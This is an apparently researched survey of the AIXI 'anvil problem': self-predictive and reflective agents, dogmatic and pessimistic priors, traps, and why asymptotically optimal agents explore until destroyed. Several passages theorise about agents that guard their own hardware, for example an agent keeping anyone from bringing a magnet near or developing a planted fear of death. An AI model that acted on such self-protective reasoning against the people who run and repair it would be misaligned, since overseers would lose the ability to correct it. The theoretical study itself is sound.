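None of these results concerns self-destruction. An agent that fails to learn a copying rule would judge the danger of an anvil poorly, but even an agent that learned every deterministic environment it lives in would not learn from this what a falling anvil does if none had ever fallen. Joint AIXI also plans like AIXI, assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step. It could believe that the case computes its actions and still make plans that rely on choosing the best actions after the case has been damaged.

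### Agents that do not trust their future selves

An example that Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander shows why this assumption is dangerous. A robot is cleaning up after a nuclear accident, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Plain AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

Suppose the robot misbehaves on half its visits to the room. A visit earns a reward of 10 if the robot behaves and 0 if it doesn't, while working outside earns 6. Plain AIXI expects 10 from every visit, no matter how many have gone wrong. Hardened AIXI learns that something in the room interferes with half its actions, so it expects 5 and stays outside.

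An agent that predicts its own behaviour can reach the same decision in another way. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI that has two sets of hypotheses, one about the environment and one about its own policy. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as it predicts. After enough bad visits to the room, it would predict its own misbehaviour there and also expect 5.

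Catt and colleagues were instead trying to show that learning from one's own behaviour can replace AIXI's exhaustive planning. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. They also proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, assuming its policy is "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on how well it would perform after actions it does not usually take. They conjectured that the condition holds except in some exotic cases.

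Wyeth says this condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". He illustrates the problem with an agent on an island that could swim to a better one. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but once in the water the agent could also choose to sink. If staying is worth 50, arriving 100 and drowning 0, an agent that thinks it is less than 50% likely to swim after jumping in will stay on the shore and never discover that it would have swum. Designers could fix this by having the agent trust its own plans, as AIXI does, but it would then go back into the radioactive room. Wyeth considers this trade-off inherent, and I think he is right.

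Even without the disputed condition, convergence to AIXI's performance would not protect Self-AIXI from the anvil. It would show only that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, and whether AIXI does well enough to survive is itself disputed.

### Reflective oracles

Self-AIXI needs its own policy to be among the policies it considers, and Catt and colleagues gave no example where it is. The agent is harder to compute than anything it can consider, which is also why AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute removed this difficulty by adding a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Where a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. A version of AIXI with this oracle can consider environments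 that contain agents as powerful as itself.

Wyeth and Hutter call this reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. A computer can approximate at least one such oracle through guesses that eventually settle, and no one has shown the same for AIXI itself. But many different oracles would work, and Wyeth knows of no natural way to pick one. The model still assumes unlimited computing power.

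*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, uses reflective oracles to supply the example that Self-AIXI lacked. It does not show that the off-policy condition holds, and a footnote says that nobody has shown this for any combination of policies and environments.

Reflective AIXI could describe a world in which the metal case contains a perfect copy of itself, which removes one of Bensinger's complaints. But if it still receives its actions as outside input, it could regard the copy as a separate machine that always acts as it does. The oracle lets the agent represent such a machine but gives it no information about whether its percepts would continue if the machine were destroyed.

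In July 2025 Wyeth combined these ideas in what he calls self-reflective AIXI. It uses a reflective oracle, predicts actions and percepts jointly, and plans one step ahead. It can learn that radiation makes it misbehave without any special repair, but it reacts to the magnet differently from hardened AIXI. It chooses left because it wants the left lever to move, and the magnet turns this into right every time. Wyeth finds this fairly reasonable, since a theory of decisions should identify the action the agent wants carried out. The robot in the lever example would still get no reward beside the magnet, but it could learn that it always pulls the wrong lever there and avoid letting anyone bring a magnet near.

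That seems to me the more useful lesson for an agent that might be crushed by an anvil. Hardened AIXI can compensate for a swap, but that ability won't help once its computer is crushed, whereas an agent that expects to act badly after damage has a reason to prevent the damage. The theory behind self-reflective AIXI is unfinished, though. Wyeth offered a proof that it acts almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own rule. He later marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate actions it does not normally take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

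### Later work and a change of position

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, whose thirteen authors include Hutter, develops the same combination much further. Its agents assign probabilities to whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions along with everything else. If the true universe is in the hypothesis class, the agents' predictions converge to the truth. The paper uses reflective oracles to build a class of universes that meets this condition.

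The paper is mainly about how two identical agents can cooperate by each treating its own choice as evidence of the other's. It matters for the anvil problem because an agent can finally have a hypothesis in which one blow ends both its percepts and its choices. But the convergence result applies only to the history the agent lives through, so it does not guarantee accurate beliefs about a blow that has not fallen.

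The agent in Ortega's *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (2026) also predicts complete histories of actions and observations, but it treats its actions as interventions and never as evidence, so its beliefs change only through the world's responses. This rule prevents the failure that Wyeth and Hutter found in joint AIXI, where actions distort the weights. But under the same rule, a robot that finds an odd action in its log cannot learn from the oddness, so with this rule alone it would still fail to detect the magnet, as plain AIXI does.

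Wyeth's claims have become more modest. He once presented a long list of replies to objections as rebuttals of nearly all criticisms of AIXI, but he has since called that description a drastic overstatement. He now considers many of the criticisms "roughly correct but insufficiently formal". For the anvil, he had only referred readers to the hardened agent. His view of that problem was always close to the critics', since he allowed from the start that the plain version of AIXI might eventually destroy itself. Unlike them, he expects that minor variations on AIXI, with a little guidance early on, would be enough in practice.

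In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), Wyeth grants that embedded agency raises strong objections to AIXI, but thinks they may matter less if AI develops gradually. He is also unsure whether embedded agency is the right way to frame the remaining problems. AIXI Labs, the research organisation he helped start in July 2026, still lists how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as an open question. It focuses more on how an agent generalises about traps, which are situations that no later action can recover from.

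## Building caution into the prior

The third reply to the anvil objection is that if experience comes too late, the designers can build knowledge of the danger into the prior. A robot that has never seen an anvil land on its own computer can still refuse to drop one there if its starting probabilities give the drop a low expected value. Whether the designers need to change anything depends on how the universal prior already treats a fatal anvil, and people in the debate disagree about that.

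### Which program is shorter

Bensinger argues that the universal prior is biased against endings because a machine that can print 0, print 1 or halt is more complicated than one that can only print 0 or 1. For any program that reproduces the robot's history and then prints "death" for ever, at least one shorter program reproduces the same history and then prints more of the same. He compares an ending to the word PINEAPPLE appearing next in a series where the agent has only ever seen numbers.

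Xia hopes that AIXI could be guided by a better-informed program. She points out that a large enough AIXItl contains a simulation of Bensinger thinking about AIXItl. Bensinger replies that for every such program there is a simpler one that agrees with it about the past and then predicts something physically absurd. AIXI has no reason to prefer the better-informed program until the two programs' predictions differ, and in the case of a falling anvil, they differ too late to save AIXI.

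Cyan, a statistician, thinks the program that predicts a continuing picture is the one that needs extra bits. Suppose a program simulates the room and reads the percepts from the robot's wires. When the anvil lands in the simulation, the simulated wires break, and the normal camera picture stops without any instruction to stop it. To continue the picture, the program would need extra lines exempting the robot from the physics that governs other objects. Bensinger's shortcut of deleting the ending does not work here, because the program contains no separate ending to delete.

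itaibn0 replied that every program has to single out the machine anyway. Cyan answered that AIXI can learn where the wires are, whereas an exemption from physics is false. That is true, but until a false line produces a wrong prediction, it lowers a program's weight no more than a true line of the same length. The lines that locate the wires make up for their length because a program without them predicts the percepts wrongly. Lines that say what follows the robot's destruction, whether true or false, add length without improving any prediction before the anvil falls.

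Bensinger's argument therefore holds for programs that treat the percepts as a pattern and add an ending to it. Cyan's holds for programs that simulate a physical world, which seem more likely to dominate the agent's predictions after long experience of such a world. But Cyan's argument shows only that normal percepts would stop. The program still needs a rule for what to print when the wires are gone, and that rule need not give a reward of 0. itaibn0's point suggests that the rule could be short whether or not it gives a reward of 0, because the program already contains the code to locate the machine.

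The count also depends on the universal machine, the imaginary computer that runs all the programs. A fatal ending might take 3 bits to encode on a machine with a built-in instruction to stop for ever, and 12 on another. This matters little for pure prediction, because changing the machine alters the length of the shortest program by at most a constant and so adds only a limited number of wrong predictions. But an agent may not survive even one of those errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that no comparable guarantee can exist for AIXI.

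### How much doubt the stakes can cover

AIXI may behave cautiously even if Bensinger is right that a program in which the anvil is fatal takes more bits. Suppose the robot considers only two programs, one in which the anvil is harmless and one in which it is fatal. The fatal program is c bits longer, so its probability is 1/(1 + 2ᶜ). The robot expects to earn another 1,000 units of reward if it lives. It is offered a one-time reward of 0.5 extra units for dropping the anvil, which it will receive whether or not the fall is fatal.

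| Extra bits (c) | Probability of death | Expected loss | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 111 | Refrains |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.98 | Refrains |
| 12 | 0.024% | 0.24 | Drops the anvil |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | Drops the anvil |

If c is 10 bits, the robot is more than 99.9% sure that the anvil is harmless, and it still refrains. Bensinger's claim that AIXI will never strongly expect an ending is therefore not enough to show that AIXI will destroy itself. But the decision reverses at 12 bits, and nobody in the debate can estimate c that precisely.

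Higher stakes make the robot more cautious, but each doubling of the reward at risk offsets only about one extra bit in the description of the fatal ending. With a million units to lose, the robot would refrain if that ending took up to 20 extra bits to describe. If it took 100, the robot would need more than 6 × 10²⁹ units at risk before it refused the 0.5.

The example also assumes that the offer comes only once. If it comes twice, a robot that survives the first drop knows that the second is safe. Before the first drop, it therefore weighs a likely gain of 1 against the same expected loss of 0.98, so it drops the anvil even at 10 bits. AIXI automatically takes the value of such information into account, so a small, recurring offer is more dangerous to it than a single offer of the same size.

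Programs in which the anvil brings treasure can also cancel the robot's caution. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and that a fatal program and a treasure program each need 10 extra bits. A robot that earns 0.8 per step and has 1,250 steps left could lose 1,000 or gain 250. Its expected net loss is about 0.73, which is more than the 0.5 reward for dropping the anvil, so it refuses. A robot that earns 0.5 per step and has 2,000 steps left could lose or gain 1,000. Its expected loss and gain cancel, so it drops the anvil for the reward.

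### Editing the hypothesis class

Xia first suggests that AIXI may not need any change. AIXI ignores all rewards beyond its horizon, which she thinks amounts to expecting to be dead by then. Bensinger answers that the programmers fix the horizon in advance, whereas a disaster can destroy the machine at any time before the horizon.

She then proposes deleting hypotheses. The programmers would list the percepts that reliably signal imminent death, remove every program that predicts more than the minimum reward after them, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Bensinger asks whether the programmers must work out in advance every sequence of pixels a webcam might show just before the end. There are about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 100 by 100 pixels. The programmers could instead use a program that recognises danger, but it would protect the robot only from the dangers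 it recognised.

A false alarm could also leave AIXI with no programs to update. Suppose the anvil stops a centimetre above the case, the recogniser classifies this as death, and the robot then earns its usual reward. Every program left in the class predicted the minimum reward, so the percept eliminates them all. The designers could avoid this by sharply cutting the weight of the unwanted programs without reducing it to zero.

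Xia also proposes letting programs print 0, 1 or 2, with 2 meaning DEATH. Bensinger points out that the label alone wouldn't stop AIXI from predicting a 2 and then more 0s and 1s. Xia therefore deletes every program that prints anything else after a 2. At that point, she says, the designers might as well add programs that halt.

This gives the agent a simple way to represent death, but AIXI already has programs that run for ever without printing another percept. The new symbol does not make programs with an ending any shorter, so c does not change. The designers could also multiply the weight of every program with an ending by 1,000, which would reduce c by about 10 bits. That would make the robot more wary of the anvil, but equally wary of opening a new door or picking up a red block. By surviving routine acts, the robot would soon rule out the programs in which those acts are fatal, but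 it would stay more wary of every act it had not tried.

Raising AIXI in a simulated hell, by contrast, gives the agent evidence about what happens without a body. Its early life fits both a program in which reward is 0 whenever the robot lacks a body and one in which reward is 0 only until the robot first gets a body. The two programs are probably of similar length, so the robot might assign a probability of around a half to returning to hell if it loses its body, which is far more than it needs to refuse the anvil.

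Bensinger expects this planted belief to produce other delusions, because the simplest programs that generate both ordinary physics and a hell may differ from ordinary physics in ways nobody intended. He adds that an agent with sound beliefs and almost any goal will come to fear death on its own, because it can't achieve much once destroyed. An agent that starts with the fear and unsound beliefs has no similar way to correct its beliefs. The fear would probably keep the robot away from the anvil, but designers would struggle to predict what else such an agent might fear.

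### Giving the agent true information

Cyan had no objection to giving an AI true information in advance, though he was not convinced that a good approximation of AIXI would need it. A lemma in Leike and Hutter shows that designers can mix any environment from AIXI's hypothesis class into a universal prior and still have a universal prior. They could give 1% of the weight to a hypothesis in which the anvil is fatal and leave 99% to the old prior. If the robot had 1,000 units at risk, its expected loss from the drop would then be at least 10, so it would refuse a single offer of 0.5.

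That 1% is hard to keep. If the designers write a complete model of the room and get one shadow wrong, the first camera image refutes the model, and the warning is lost with it. They can avoid this by attaching the warning to the universal prior's own predictions. The added hypothesis would predict whatever AIXI would have predicted anyway until the case breaks, and a reward of 0 from then on, so ordinary experience could never count against it. But the hypothesis would need a test, written in terms of percepts and actions, for when the case is about to break. To write that test, the designers would again have to list the signs of death.

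Another commenter, christopherj, suggested putting the same knowledge into the agent's goals by multiplying its utility by zero if a certain computer stops working. He expected such an agent to act as if it had a "genocidally dangerous fear of death", whether or not it understood death. Somebody replied that the agent would avoid the anvil but would also never improve itself. Like the hypothesis, this goal requires the agent to tell from its percepts whether the computer has stopped.

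Bensinger would replace the prior. His preferred agent looks for a simple, lawful universe that contains something with its experiences, together with "bridge hypotheses" that link parts of that universe to what it perceives. Destroying those parts could then mean the end of its experience, without the prior needing a special clause for this. Xia objects that Bensinger has not done the mathematics, and Bensinger accepts that his proposal might prove even more flawed than AIXI. A commenter called laofmoonster doubted that bridges would help, because nothing in a bridge marks one end as the agent itself.

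Anyone who defends AIXI by repairing its prior concedes part of Bensinger's case, because Bensinger blames the prior as well as the lack of data. The concession is smaller if AIXI never had a single correct prior. Leike and Hutter's results support that view, but they also show that a universal prior can do great harm.

### A prior that enforces any policy

Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow a policy that someone else has chosen because it expects deviating from it to be worse. They assume that the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. They scale the value of a policy to the same range.

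Choose any computable policy, such as sorting blocks for ever, and a small number ε, say 0.01. Let ξ stand for AIXI's usual predictions, averaged over all its programs. Now define an environment ν that matches ξ for as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0, and it does so for ever after. The dogmatic prior combines the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

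The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition allows. While the robot sorts blocks, ν and ξ predict exactly the same percepts, so their odds stay at 1 to 0.01. The robot therefore remains about 99% sure that any other action leads to hell. In the remaining 1%, the other action can earn at most the maximum value of 1, so its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. If the robot expects sorting to be worth 0.5, it keeps sorting, and it would stop only if that value fell to about 0.01.

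This prior keeps the robot from dropping the anvil, but the same construction works if the chosen policy is to sort blocks for 99 steps and then drop the anvil on the case. If ξ gives the drop a future value above 0.01, AIXI drops the anvil because it expects a worse outcome if it doesn't.

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior still maximises its expected reward under that prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, although others may do better in a particular environment. Leike and Hutter describe a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. They also show that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy can be made the only optimal one by choosing a suitable universal prior.

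They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a finite lifetime. It averages over so many scrambled versions of the agent's actions that every action has the same expected reward. Whether an AIXI with this prior drops the anvil then depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule its designers chose.

Leike and Hutter call both priors unnatural, but a rule that excludes them is hard to state. One candidate rule accepts a universal machine only if it can run a standard machine's programs with a short translator. With ε at 0.01, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs a translator of only about 7 bits. For the standard machine to run that machine's programs, the translator needs at most a constant number of bits plus the shortest descriptions of the standard machine, the enforced policy and ε, and these descriptions may also be short. The rule also doesn't specify which machine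 is standard. In an online discussion of their paper, one reader guessed that any ordinary programming language would be safe, but admitted that nobody knows.

Designers could still use a dogmatic prior to enforce a policy they trust to be safe, but they would have to write that policy first. AIXI's intelligence would add almost nothing to it, because the robot would reject a better way of sorting blocks for the same reason it rejected the anvil.

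### Pessimism about what the agent does not know

In 2014, an AIXI specialist commenting on Bensinger's arguments suggested that a pessimistic AIXI might be very easy to control and still very capable, though it would need some prodding to do anything. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines such an agent and proves several results about it. The method changes how the agent uses its probabilities without changing the probabilities themselves.

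The agent ranks its world-models from most to least probable and takes them in order until they cover more than a fixed share β of its belief. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and it picks the policy for which this worst case is highest. The agent is therefore pessimistic even when its models make complete predictions, whereas the pessimism Wyeth and Hutter studied applies only to missing probability.

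In the earlier example with c at 12, the harmless program had a probability of about 99.976%. A pessimist with β at 99% considers only that program and drops the anvil. With β at 99.98%, it must also include the fatal program, and the worst case becomes the loss of all 1,000 units. It then refuses the 0.5 and would refuse any offer below 1,000. AIXI accepts a high stake if the probability of death is low enough, whereas the pessimist ignores that probability once the fatal program is in the group.

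Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the agent's models. They also give the agent a mentor who can act for it, and assume that the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers. They require observed rewards to stay above some positive number, which is awkward for an agent that might die, since a dead agent receives no reward. The performance results rely on this assumption, but the proof of the main safety result does not appear to.

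The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. A program must be able to tell within certain limits of time and memory, from the agent's history and its next action, whether E is occurring. The designers don't have to write that program or even know that E is a danger. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is then at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the starting weight of the true environment, and c_E is the weight of a "doomed" copy of that environment relative to w(μ). The doomed copy behaves exactly like the true environment until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

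Until E happens, both environments predict the same percepts, so no experience can lower the copy's weight relative to the true environment's. The true environment's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so with β close enough to 1 the copy probably stays in the group. A policy that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent prefers any policy with a higher one. If every policy has a worst-case value of 0, the agent defers to the mentor.

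Suppose the true environment has a weight of 1/2 and the doomed copy takes 10 extra bits to describe. With β at 99.9999%, the chance that the agent ever causes E first is at most about 0.2%. If the doomed copy takes 20 extra bits, the same β gives no guarantee, because the formula falls below 0. More complicated dangers therefore need more pessimism. A starting weight of 1/2 may also seem far too high for the true description of a whole world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the mentor could control the agent for a long initial period, after which the weight could be quite large.

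This approach suits the anvil problem better than any of Xia's proposals, because nobody has to list the signs of death. The agent is still Cartesian and does not know what the case contains, but it avoids crushing the case because nobody has crushed it before. The guarantee would not cover a danger that leaves no trace in the history and does not depend on a recognisable action, such as a hidden fault that could destroy the robot at any moment.

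The doomed copy closely resembles the hell in the dogmatic prior, because both match ordinary experience until the agent does something new and then give it no reward forever. Somebody chooses the policy that the threat enforces in the dogmatic prior, whereas the pessimistic agent's threats come from the breadth of its hypothesis class and apply to departures from whatever has already happened.

The theorem applies to both good and bad events. If a robot's job is to cure a disease that nobody has ever cured, the first cure is also an unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably leave it to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove a corollary that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably see no use in causing any given new event. Complete pessimism would be worse, because AIXI's hypothesis class contains a hell for every possible action, so every policy would have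 a worst-case value close to 0. Cohen and Hutter also cite earlier experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a moderately pessimistic agent can still be useful. The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards 0. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. It can do this without trying anything unfamiliar, because heads and tails have both happened many times.

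They expect larger gains in complicated environments, where a 99% pessimist could use patterns that are 99% likely to be real but that people often miss. They present this as an informal argument. The trade-off remains, because a β low enough to let the agent act on unfamiliar patterns may also leave out the model in which the anvil is fatal. The full agent is also feasible to compute only with very simple model classes, so any practical version would need approximations that might lose the guarantee.

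### Caution that experience cannot correct

A cautious prior lasts because the agent never tests it. Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's difficulties to this lack of exploration, which preserves the prior's initial bias. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* repeats the warning that a bad prior can keep AIXI on an inferior policy forever, provided the policy's true value is not too small.

For the anvil, this has four possible outcomes:

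| The robot's prior | If the anvil is fatal | If the anvil is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | It survives and never confirms the danger | It gives up the 0.5 and never discovers its mistake |
| Bold | It dies before it can learn anything | It earns the 0.5 and learns that the anvil is safe |

Leike and Hutter name a class of environments in which the prior matters less. If an agent can always get from any situation to any other, and it looks further and further ahead as time passes, its performance eventually approaches the best possible. A robot in such an environment could try the anvil and recover from whatever happened, but the result does not apply to a robot that can die.

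Designers who want the robot to survive therefore have a reason to prefer too much caution to too little. Excess caution becomes a bigger problem as the robot refuses more harmless actions, which may include using better tools, repairing its own hardware and doing the task it was built for. The robot cannot correct this by studying its own records, because as long as it leaves the anvil alone, it receives the same percepts whether the anvil is fatal or harmless.

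## Fatal mistakes allow no second trial

The robot could find out whether the anvil is fatal by dropping it on itself, but it could use the answer only if it survived. Critics raise this objection against every defence of AIXI that relies on experience, because an agent can't learn from a trial that destroys it.

That reasoning supports a weak claim, that an agent cannot learn from its own death. Critics sometimes draw a much stronger claim from it, that an agent therefore cannot learn to avoid death. The stronger claim needs an extra premise, which is step 4 below:

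1. An agent learns from an act only if it can use the result.
2. A fatal act leaves no agent to use the result.
3. So no agent learns from its own fatal act.
4. Nothing that the agent can survive resembles the fatal act closely enough to warn it.
5. So no agent can learn to avoid a fatal act before committing it.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. If anything, AIXI's problem is worse than they imply, because each risk it survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe. Step 4 is true of only some dangers.

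Suppose the robot has dropped weights of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms on the metal case, breaking some components each time and lowering its reward by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step respectively. A program in which damage grows with weight predicts a disaster if a 50-kilogram anvil falls on the case. A program in which damage stops growing above 3 kilograms might need 10 extra bits, which would give it about a thousandth of the first program's prior probability. The robot has therefore learnt from the smaller drops to expect a large loss from dropping the anvil, which it has never tried.

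Suppose that one switch on a wall of identical switches turns off the cooling for the robot's computer. The robot has flipped 100 of the others without harm. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives the next switch a 1 in 102 chance of being harmful. Here the harmless flips do resemble the fatal one, and the resemblance misleads the robot. No general argument about learning can settle both cases. Anyone who makes the strong claim has to say which danger they mean and how the agent's prior generalises to it.

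### Traps, and worlds where every mistake can be repaired

A trap is a loss that no later action can undo. Death is one example, and a robot stuck forever at the bottom of a well is in another. Many learning theorems exclude traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with suitable actions. The recoverable environments in which AIXI's performance approaches the best possible are of this kind.

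Theorists make the assumption because of how they measure success. An agent's regret is the reward it misses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Theorists usually want regret to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Suppose a robot could earn 1 per step, but tries a bad lever and needs 20 steps to recover. Its regret is 20, which over 10,000 steps is 0.002 per step. If the lever is a trap and the robot pulls it at step 5, its regret after 10,000 steps is nearly 10,000 and grows by 1 with each further step.

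An algorithm that tries everything can therefore have low regret in an ergodic environment, where every mistake can be repaired, but may lose everything in other environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, call it well known that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps if there are any. They note that an algorithm that assumes noise follows a bell curve often does only slightly worse on real noise, whereas one that assumes every mistake can be repaired may fail catastrophically. They also observe that parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck.

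Theorists have done less work on environments with traps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) calls the theory of irreversible costs limited and says the most common approach is to let the agent ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with the ability to transfer what the agent learns between similar states. It proves that under standard assumptions, both the agent's regret and its requests for help grow more slowly than time, even though some changes are irreversible.

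That result contradicts the strong claim in its most general form, because the agent learns to do well where some mistakes are fatal without making them all. But the result depends on a mentor and on similar states having similar effects on the agent. The wall of switches violates the second condition unless something marks the dangerous switch.

### Two buttons

In the simplest trap, skill cannot help. A robot faces two buttons and knows that it is in one of two worlds. In the left world, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and pressing the right button gives 0. In the right world, the rewards are reversed. The first press is final, and the robot has no evidence beforehand about which world it is in.

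If the robot presses left with probability p, its average reward per step is p in the left world and 1 − p in the right world. These add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. A coin flip guarantees an average of 1/2 in both worlds, and no policy guarantees more. This is an average over many robots, since each robot gets either the full reward or none. Neither more computing power nor a correct theory of where the robot's mind is located would help.

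Hutter discussed this case in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 paper in which he proposed AIXI, and called the two outcomes heaven and hell. The example shows why agents cannot have a guarantee like the one for pure prediction. Whatever an agent presses first, that choice is catastrophic in some world. A predictor does not have this problem because its guesses don't affect what happens next.

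He gave another example in which exactly one of a very large number of outputs earns a reward. With 1,000 buttons, an agent may have to press 999 wrong ones before it finds the right one, but it is guaranteed to find it eventually. If one of the wrong buttons is fatal and the agent tries them in random order, it is as likely to reach the fatal button first as the rewarding one, so it dies half the time.

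Hutter later suggested counting an agent's wrong decisions instead of its lost reward, because it seems harsh to blame an agent heavily for one choice it lacked the information to make well. By that count, a robot in hell has made only one mistake. This is a fair way to judge the robot's reasoning, but it doesn't measure how much the robot's owner has lost.

The two-button case differs from the anvil case in how much the agent may know beforehand. Hutter also pointed out that weak guarantees can become useful once the agent has received enough information about its environment, in any form. Suppose a sign above the buttons names the right one 90% of the time. A robot that follows the sign averages 0.9 in both worlds. A robot that has spent years among falling objects and broken machines may have similar evidence about the anvil, provided its prior lets it interpret that evidence correctly.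 The two-button case shows that no agent is safe in every possible world, but it leaves open whether an agent with long experience of our world could be safe in it.

### Agents that must try everything

Because no agent can do well from the start in every environment, theorists have looked for weaker guarantees. One is asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent to eventually act as well as one that knew the true environment. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value to shrink to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time.

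Both versions compare the agent with the best that anyone could do from the agent's present position. A robot that pressed the wrong button therefore counts as optimal from then on, because nobody could do better in hell. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent cannot safely meet even this lenient standard.

By their theorem, if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in an environment without a heaven, then any event it might cause will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause it with more than some fixed probability. When the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because the opportunities may continue but no longer make up a steady fraction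 of the agent's time.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the No Heaven Assumption is that no way of acting in the true environment has a value that approaches the maximum. The agent may still receive maximum rewards infinitely often, as long as they don't fill nearly all of the future it cares about. The theorem also assumes that the agent is optimal in every computable environment, and the proof relies heavily on the strange ones.

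Suppose the robot gets endless opportunities to drop the anvil but drops it only three times. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the fourth drop, then give the maximum reward forever. Because the robot never makes the fourth drop, it has the same experiences and rewards in both environments. In the second, it keeps missing the maximum reward, so the gap between its value and the best possible value never closes. The robot is therefore not asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning rules out any other finite number of drops, including zero.

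An asymptotically optimal robot must therefore keep dropping the anvil for as long as it can. If each drop has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 100 drops is about 37%, and of surviving 1,000 about 0.004%. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to jump. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

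The alternative to destruction is that the agent becomes unable to destroy itself by any means. Putting its computer in an impregnable vault would not be enough, because that prevents only one kind of destruction. A robot in the real world would have to give up most of what it can do, which is why Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They mention that mental hospitals recognise even a pen as something a patient could use for self-harm. The theorem puts no time limit on either outcome, so an agent could work safely for a very long time first.

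This happens, for example, with Thompson sampling, one method for achieving weak asymptotic optimality. The agent draws one hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability, acts for a while as though it were true, and then draws again. If the robot gives a 0.1% probability to treasure under the anvil, it acts on that hypothesis about once in every thousand draws, even if it thinks the anvil is almost certainly fatal.

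Cohen and colleagues also ran approximations of this agent and two other asymptotically optimal agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents started with a 25% probability of a trap in every square, so they could represent the danger. Averaged over 20 runs, they did worse than an agent that left exploration to a mentor, because they explored until they fell into the traps. The experiment is small and the agents planned only six steps ahead, but it separates representing a danger from avoiding it, which the anvil debate tends to conflate.

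### Why AIXI can stop exploring

The theorem does not apply directly to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. It explores only when it expects to gain from doing so, so it can stop exploring.

In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a simplified version of AIXI has two buttons. The safe one always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent starts with a 50% probability that the second button always gives 0 and a 25% probability that it gives 1 from the beginning. With rewards discounted by 10% per step and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, never trying the second button is worth 0.5. Trying it once at the start, and staying with it if it gives 1, is worth 0.5875, so the agent has a reason to explore.

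After an unsuccessful try at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the second button never gives a reward. One more try is then worth at most 0.46, against 0.5 for the safe button, so the agent stops trying. It would never discover rewards that began at step one million, so it is not asymptotically optimal, but stopping also protects it from anything lethal that the button might eventually do. Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable, given their theorem. In 2014, an anonymous specialist commenting on Bensinger's arguments had similarly called AIXI's lack of a universal guarantee a blessing and said that more exploratory versions would be much harder to control.

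Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on itself out of curiosity therefore describes the asymptotically optimal agents better than it describes AIXI. Those agents keep trying to drop an anvil on themselves until they die or cannot reach one.

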